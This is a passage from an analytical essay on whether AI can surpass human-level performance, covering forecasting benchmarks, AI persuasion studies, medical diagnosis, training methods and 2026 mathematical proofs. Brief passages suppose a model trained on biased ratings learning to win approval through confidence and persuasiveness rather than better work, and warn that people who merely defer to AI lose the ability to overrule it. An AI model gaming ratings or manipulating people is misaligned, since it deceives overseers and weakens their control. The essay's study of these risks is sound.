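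Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than copying that price would have, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for multiple tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

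Superforecasters and an AI system from the company Cassi both came close to convincingly beating the market price. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market (lower is better). If that lead was not luck, at least a sixth of the market's error was reducible, even with thousands of people betting money.

AI has beaten experts more clearly at predicting company earnings. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that the startup's AI beat Wall Street estimates in 40 of 50 comparisons. Fifty coin tosses would give 40 or more heads only about once in 84,000 tries. But companies report earnings every quarter, so there is much more past data to learn from than in geopolitics. And if analysts' estimates tend to be too low, a program could win often just by raising them.

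According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, and AI solved one in September. A single surprise of that size could be bad luck, but forecasters could reduce repeated underestimates by raising their estimates, so those errors are not irreducible.

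### Persuasion and diagnosis

AI has gone further past experts in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), analyzed 18,978 conversations in which people or AI systems tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it in advance, practiced for hours and could win £1,000.

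The second prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized an earlier study that tested whether AI could get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A donation costs money but may be what the donor wants to do with it, so a test based on donations can't settle the prediction.

Researchers can't ethically run a direct test on a large scale, because they would have to persuade people to do things they would regret. In a mild version, participants could choose between £5 and £10 while a persuader argued for the £5, and nobody else would get the money they gave up.

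Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep up with AI because they consider speed the main human weakness and think it rarely matters outside tasks such as chess. But in the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI won because it could quickly produce more information. Even after experts had practiced against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said at key moments, they could tie with it only if it was limited to human writing speed and message length.

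Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they haven't settled how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as impatience. If slow typing counts as one of these, their prediction becomes harder to refute but less useful, because outside a laboratory nobody has to slow the AI down.

They made no specific prediction about medicine, but diagnosis is one test of their broader claim that people are near the limit in many areas. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its AI system MAI-DxO, which it summarized in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

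| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Since the AI got 83% of the hard cases right, irreducible error can account for at most about 17% of them. The physicians got 64% wrong, so they were at least 47 percentage points below the ceiling.

But the physicians were generalists with reference materials, and a hospital would normally call in specialists for such difficult cases. A team of specialists might have come much closer to the AI. Published cases also tend to be ones that were eventually solved, so they may contain less irreducible error than ordinary practice, where some patients recover or die without a firm diagnosis.

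### Why would the limit be at the human level?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to think people are already close to the minimum. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts and found that they did little better than chance. He later identified superforecasters, who did much better, and others then improved on individual forecasters by combining forecasts. A ceiling set at the best human performance of 1980 or 2010 would have been too low.

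Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they count training, data and tools as part of human ability, rather than treating it as fixed by biology. They would therefore expect a history of improvement. This clarification is fair, but it makes their prediction harder to test. If an AI discovers a better method and human teams adopt it a month later, the AI no longer seems to be ahead. A useful test would have to specify in advance which tools the people may use.

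Commenters on the AI Futures Project's response discuss whether the best performers are close together in ability, as they should be if they had all reached the same limit. One thinks they are, because Aristotle, Euler and Einstein seem roughly comparable even though the world's population grew enormously between their lifetimes.

The best thinkers from small and large populations would be close in ability even without a ceiling. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 50 million people will typically be about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight billion about 6.3, so having 160 times as many people adds less than one standard deviation. Another reader suggests that great thinkers may also be alike because the pelvis limits everyone's head size. Neither explanation would apply to machines.

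### People working with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should compare AI with people using AI, because the ability to use tools sets human intelligence apart. A person with a calculator is as good at arithmetic as the calculator. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

The trouble with this comparison is that someone who accepts every answer from an AI performs exactly as well as the AI. People with AI can therefore always achieve a tie, however little they contribute. It is more informative to measure what the person adds. If the person overrides the AI in a share *h* of cases, then

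change in accuracy = *h* × (person's accuracy in those cases − AI's accuracy in those cases).

Suppose the person overrides the AI in 10% of cases and is right in 50% of those cases, but the AI would have been right in 60% of them. The team's accuracy is then one percentage point lower than the AI's alone.

Critics point to chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games in which people played with help from programs, and for years such teams could beat programs playing alone. The programs kept improving until their human partners had almost nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can now hardly do better than defer to the program. They attribute this to the machine's speed and don't expect the same in most other areas.

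Forecasting may be more like chess than they think. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, after working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, he thought they nearly could. He sees their speed as an enormous advantage, because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks we should now ask how much human supervision these systems still need.

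This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will be able to keep control of AI. They think AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people who use it. But if people match the AI only by deferring to it, they won't be able to tell when to overrule it.

### Learning from human writing

Randomness would limit any mind, however it had learned. The second proposed ceiling applies only to machines that learn from people. Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, mistakes included. Suppose that 60% of writers answer a certain question correctly and 40% give the same wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of *q* and the wrong one 1 − *q*, training gives it an average penalty of

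−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when *q*, the probability the model gives the right answer, is 0.6. If *q* were 0.9, the penalty would be 0.98. Training by prediction alone therefore pushes a model toward being wrong as often as people are.

Even training a model to predict human writing does not limit it exactly to human ability, because writing records facts that nobody worked out by thinking. For example, a scientific paper describes an experiment and then its results. To predict the results from the description, a model would have to foresee what the scientists could learn only by running the experiment. Still, a model that mostly copies people will copy many of their errors, and developers have several ways to overcome these errors.

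If people make different mistakes, averaging their answers tends to cancel the errors. Suppose 101 people answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. A language model can achieve something similar by always giving its most probable answer, which in this example would be right every time.

Averaging can't correct an error that most people share. If only 20% know the right answer and the rest hold the same misconception, the majority will always be wrong. For numerical estimates that are equally reliable and have no shared bias, the variance of the average of *n* estimates is

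σ²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*),

where σ² is the variance of one estimate's error and *ρ* is the correlation between errors. If *ρ* is 0.5, averaging a million estimates does little more than halve the variance. Adding poor forecasters can also make matters worse. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

**Combining expertise.** A problem might require knowledge from four specialties, each familiar to one person in a thousand. If knowing one made people no more likely to know another, only one person in a trillion would know all four, so probably nobody alive would. A model could learn each specialty from different books and solve the problem without being better than the specialists at any of them. Combining expertise helps when the necessary knowledge is already written down, but not when the solution requires a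 measurement nobody has made.

**Self-play.** AlphaZero learned chess from little more than the rules and games against itself, and became better than any human player. It didn't need human examples, because the rules determine who has won. Since it was playing itself, its opponent improved whenever it did, so the games never became too easy to learn from.

**Checking answers.** Developers can do something similar in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. This works without anyone knowing the solution in advance, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. If 1% of its attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from. If one in a million succeeds, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing any. Developers therefore need a supply of hard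 problems that the model can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves.

### The proofs of 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether AI can go beyond its sources, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

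The Riemann proof shows that a mathematician and an AI together could do what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. It is weaker evidence about AI working alone, because Alpöge helped choose the approach. People also guided Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of objects called class groups. The website Radar Digital reported in December that the mathematician Carlo Pagano had directed the team of AI agents that found the proof.

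AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem, in September, but how much people contributed is disputed. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution for fluids under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without an outside force.

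The clearest example of AI going beyond people on its own is its solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An internal model at Anthropic found a counterexample, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December. The company's researchers then confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks. People had posed the problem and developed the mathematics the model learned from, but they hadn't found the answer in decades of trying.

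These results refute both the idea that training on human writing must hold AI at the human level and the ceiling claim for mathematical proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. If mathematicians had already been close to the best possible performance, so many problems would not have been within reach.

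Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to the post. This suggests that AI's success did not come mostly from searching for counterexamples, which would have made it a narrower achievement.

Mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind that limits forecasting, because a proof doesn't depend on chance events. AI could therefore far surpass people in mathematics and still be unable to predict elections much better than they can.

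### When nobody can check the answer

Most kinds of work are harder to check than a proof. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer can check whether a program has sorted a legal request into the right category, but good lawyers can disagree about how to write a filing. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble what professionals do.

Developers can have people rate an AI's answers instead. Many people can recognize work that is better than their own, just as a diner can appreciate a meal he couldn't cook. An AI trained on ratings could therefore surpass its raters' skill, but its progress depends on how well they judge its answers.

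Suppose that a rating is the true quality of an answer plus a random error. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a highly rated answer is above average by only

σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²)

of the amount by which its rating is above average, where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If these are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. If the errors vary three times as much as quality does, only a tenth is. Random errors slow an AI's improvement but don't stop it at the human level.

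Consistent rating errors are more serious than random ones. If raters prefer confident answers, training will make a model more confident whether or not it is right. AI can already be more persuasive than experts, so it might get better at earning high ratings without its work improving as much.

For some tasks, the answer arrives slowly. A political forecast may take months to resolve, and the result shows little about whether the forecast was good, because it takes hundreds of questions to distinguish reliably between someone who says 70% and someone who says 80%. A developer therefore learns much less from one resolved forecast than from one checked proof.

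Tests can also be dangerous. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and feedback much like AlphaZero's, but this took more than two decades instead of hours because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to experiment on people, as with new drugs or economic policies, and they don't think societies should let it experiment as fast as it could.

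The AI Futures Project replies that the delay depends on how much a machine learns from each experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving doesn't require decades of practice. An AI that learned at least as efficiently would need fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project also notes that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, which could teach an efficient enough learner a great deal about people.

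There is no obvious reason for a machine's learning efficiency to stop at the human level, but efficient learning can't supply information that the evidence lacks. If two economic theories fit all past data equally well, a better mind may design a better experiment to choose between them, but it still has to wait for the result.

Some questions, including many in philosophy, may never have an outcome that shows which answer is right. Researchers can then score an AI only by how well it agrees with human experts. An AI with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, just as one with worse judgment would.
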